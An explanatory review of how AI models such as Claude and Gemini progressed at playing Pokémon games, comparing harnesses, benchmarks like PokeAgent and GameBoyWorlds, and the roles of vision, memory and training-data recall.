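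A year later, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) provided a better human baseline. It timed people and models on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, up to the first badge. Average players took 1 hour 22 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months after 3.7 Sonnet, took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, roughly 5 to 15 times as long. The game and the model are different, but the result suggests that Bradshaw was about right on the size of the gap, even though his source for human playing time was poor.

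Journalists made much the same complaint. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon* reprints parts of an Ars Technica article that called some of the play "distinctly sub-human". The article's examples included Claude returning to towns it had already completed and repeatedly talking to a character with nothing useful to say. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* pointed out that children had been beating the game for generations.

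Hershey didn't dispute any of this. He told Ars Technica that Claude was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all". He suspected that its training data contained few detailed descriptions of anything that looks like a Game Boy screen, and he thought it would do better with more realistic graphics. He also said that Claude struggled to keep track of what it had already tried.

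It matters which of these problems was the main one, because most software that agents use at work doesn't look like a Game Boy game. In his first essay, Bradshaw blamed weak executive function, the ability to set priorities, hold several goals in mind and drop a failing plan. A month later, in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he wrote that vision might be the main obstacle.

*Research Notes*, an account of running models from three companies on Hershey's basic code, has evidence for both views. Adding an overlay that coloured blocked squares red and open ones cyan helped, but Claude and Gemini would still decide that open ground was a building and walk up and down looking for the door. A player who paid attention to the colours couldn't make that mistake, so poor vision was probably not the whole problem.

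### The model or the harness

In April 2025 Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, on a stream inspired by Claude's. It had got almost twice as far as Claude, with about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000 or so. It finished the game in May, though with "significant technical support", according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. That run took 813 hours. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a benchmark on finishing video games quickly, gives 406.5 hours over two attempts, but that shorter time probably belongs to a second run.

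Bradshaw argued that the two streams couldn't show which model was better. Gemini's harness had the same main parts as Claude's, including a critic, but it also gave Gemini more detailed labels on the screenshots and a text map. These helped a lot because neither model could read the screen well.

Bradshaw thought Claude had the better pathfinding tool, but a commenter disagreed. Claude's tool, Navigator, reaches only points on the current screen, while Gemini's pathfinder could cross half a map if Gemini had already explored the area. A maze that took Claude all day might take Gemini a turn or two on a return visit, and Gemini would still retain its reason for entering.

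Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the Gemini stream and kept developing his harness during the run. On 14 April he added the pathfinder, which got Gemini through a maze in the criminal gang's hideout. He also told Gemini it had to talk to one gang member twice to get a key. He asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark and attributed Gemini's lead to a "better framework". Hershey, who had deliberately kept his own harness simple, said it would be trivial to build a better program for beating the game with Claude.

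Even with the extra help, Gemini made some of Claude's mistakes. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) describes how false statements got into its list of goals, after which it kept pursuing impossible or irrelevant things. It also let its whole team faint to get out of a place, as Claude had done in Mt. Moon. In stressful situations, it sometimes stopped using its pathfinder. The harness strongly affected how much time both models lost to such mistakes.

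Zhang later removed much of the help, and Gemini went on to finish Pokémon games with weaker and weaker harnesses. Around March 2026, it finished Blue with a harness comparable to Claude's. Gemini's harness for that run had no ready-made map, pathfinder or boulder-puzzle helper, although Gemini could write its own pathfinding programs. The stronger harness is a good explanation for Gemini's lead in 2025, but Gemini also finished Blue with a modest one before any Claude model finished.

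Claude's harness changed too. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Hershey replaced the collection of memory files with a single file. Over the following year, he removed the critic, much of the general advice in the prompt, some hints about reading the screen, and limits on Claude's notes and button presses. Other changes made the game easier. By the time Opus 4.5 played, the harness marked the floor tiles that spin the player around as obstacles and waited for the spinning to stop before taking a screenshot. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots to look at later.

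Opus 4.7 could also queue more button presses in one turn, and it could press A several times in a row to get through dialogue and menus. This makes its step counts hard to compare with those of earlier models. A walk of 20 squares takes four steps at five presses each, but only one step if Claude can queue all 20. One viewer thought Opus 4.7 had probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Nobody has run the older models on the newer harness to measure the difference it makes.

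OpenAI's GPT-5 had finished Red in 6,470 steps, but it used a different harness from Claude's, so comparing their step counts meant little. Karten and colleagues designed their challenge to address this problem. Every agent plays the same part of Emerald, with the same 15 milestones, ending with the first badge. Agents receive their Pokémon's species, levels and health, but not the state of puzzles or the position of moving obstacles. The researchers also describe each system by what it can see, its tools, its memory, its feedback and any extra training. They test several models on one harness and several harnesses with similar models.

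Both the model and the harness turned out to matter. On the researchers' harness, Google's Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, far less time than Claude Sonnet 4.5. General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code lost track of where they were in the game, although they used the same kinds of models. Without any harness, models made almost no progress.

The challenge also keeps the game running while an agent thinks, so it penalizes slow models, unlike Hershey's setup. The agent that needed the fewest steps, 649, ranked fifth by time. The test stops at the first badge, which makes it short enough to repeat but leaves out the long dungeons where Claude's runs stalled.

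### Badges after 3.7 Sonnet

When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, reporters wrote that it had played Pokémon for 24 hours continuously. In its announcement, Anthropic praised the "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 had written for itself while playing, but gave no badge count. A Wired reporter then asked Hershey in person and learned that Opus 4 had won three badges, the same number as 3.7 Sonnet.

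The two reports are compatible because the 24 hours measure only how long the model stayed on task, and it could have been lost during that time. Opus 4 did seem to keep better track of events. Hershey told viewers that it became more distressed than earlier models when it was stuck, because it knew how many steps it had wasted, and that he had to reassure it that nothing was wrong.

Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't get further in the story either, though some reached the sticking point sooner. The number of badges stayed the same for about nine months as Anthropic released new models, so it didn't reflect whatever those models did better.

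Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, finally got past the gang's hideout and Erika's gym. It recognized important buildings as soon as they came into view, and it could repeat a route if it had written the directions down. It still spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling Erika's gym looking for the entrance, which was behind a small tree that the player has to cut down. Opus 4.5 gave up, played other parts of the game for 13,000 steps, and found the tree almost at once when it came back.

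Opus 4.5 won all eight badges but got stuck in Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps, far fewer than Opus 4.5, and then stayed there for months.

This looked like a vision problem, which the zoom tool was probably meant to solve, but poor reasoning and poor memory also contributed. One viewer had seen Opus 4.6 notice the switch as an odd-looking tile and dismiss it as decoration, whereas a person who had to push a boulder onto something would try the one tile that looked different. The model also once wrote down what a switch looked like, used the note to solve some puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying up its memory.

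Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, and in May 2026 it became the first Claude model to finish the game. It was also lucky that it never had a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move earlier models had often used to escape from caves when they were confused. Using Dig reset the puzzles they had partly solved. Opus 4.7's team was full of Pokémon that couldn't learn the move, and it later threw away the item that teaches it. It needed more than one attempt at the Elite Four and the rival. After a close defeat, it bought healing items before trying again.

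A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. Previous Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. This run is the strongest evidence against the complaint that Claude's progress was due to the harness, since hardly any harness was left. FireRed has clearer graphics than Red, however, so the run doesn't show that Fable 5 would find Red equally easy.

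By January 2026, Hershey sounded more confident in the game as a test than he had when he spoke to Engadget. He told the Wall Street Journal that it was a "great way" to see how a model was doing and to evaluate it "in a quantitative way", according to iPhone in Canada's *Why Your Childhood Pokémon Games Are the Newest Test for Advanced AI* (2026).

The runs only partly support him. Each new Opus model from 4.5 on did better than the last, but one unnoticed floor tile held up two of them for a long time. Comparing how many steps the models took on each part of the game is more informative than comparing how far they got, as long as the harness stays the same.

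Some evidence also suggests that Pokémon measures something standard tests don't. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' results in Pokémon battles with their scores on other benchmarks and found an average correlation of only 0.45. But battles were the part of the game that Claude handled well from the start, so this result is weak evidence about finding a way through a cave.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

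A commenter on Bradshaw's first essay predicted that a lab would eventually beat the game and impress many people. He said he would then point out that the whole discussion of how a model should beat Pokémon had been in its training data. His point had some merit. Gemini's first run got past Cerulean City partly by recalling that the way out was behind a tree on the east side, and later Claude models recalled this too.

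*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured models' recall of Pokémon games. Leading models gave nearly perfect answers when asked how to progress through Red, but got less than 30% right for Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, two little-known fan-made games.

The researchers then let one agent, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play both Red and Brown. In Red, it first planned to walk out of town to make Professor Oak appear, a trigger it couldn't have learned from the screen. Within 100 turns of its loop, it had got a starter, beaten its rival, reached Viridian City and started back with Oak's parcel. Then its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose another starter. In Brown, where the first Pokémon is in the next town to the south, it never left the starting town.

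This is good evidence that early progress in Red can come from memory, but weaker evidence about the rest of the game, because the agent soon got stuck in Red too. Karten and colleagues argue that turning such knowledge into thousands of good decisions is a different skill from recalling it, and Claude's runs support this. Opus 4.5 knew the general plot but still spent weeks in single buildings. Memory could even mislead it and other models. Most later Pokémon games give Pokémon Centers red roofs, so every model at first mistook the blue-roofed one in Cerulean City for a shop.

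Fable 5 played through FireRed without hand-built help three months before Ashok and colleagues' paper appeared. They conclude that even frontier models can't play through a game like Pokémon without such help, but they tested smaller, cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The best of these completed 49.3% of 500 short tasks. The paper's stronger point is about unfamiliar games, which the FireRed run didn't test.

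Some viewers also wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 specifically on Pokémon. There is no sign that it did. Opus 4.7 played only somewhat better than Opus 4.6, and special training would probably have produced a larger jump.

### The forecasts of 2025

Hershey was right that 3.7 Sonnet would not finish the game. He also expected the Safari Zone to be a major obstacle, but it turned out to be fairly easy. Opus 4.5 got through it in about 8,000 steps by searching methodically and keeping good notes. It left behind an item it needed for Victory Road, but later went back and found it quickly.

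The office tower, Silph Co., took Opus 4.5 about 50,000 steps, more than the whole run up to that point. The player has to find a key card on the floor of the tower, but Opus 4.5 treated items on the floor as worthless. When it saw the card at all, it often mistook the card for a person. The ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island took 112,000 steps, because Claude couldn't work out which switches opened which barriers and kept writing wrong conclusions in its notes.

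Hershey's worry about inefficient paths was sensible for 3.7 Sonnet, which never reached the Safari Zone. False beliefs hindered Opus 4.5 far more than inefficient walking did.

The Information had also asked whether finishing the game would be a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. "We'd be a lot closer," Penn said with a laugh, and Hershey said it would make him "question some things". After Opus 4.7 finished the game, a long-time viewer wrote that he thought it was smarter than Opus 4.6, but not by a big leap, and that many small improvements had finally added up.
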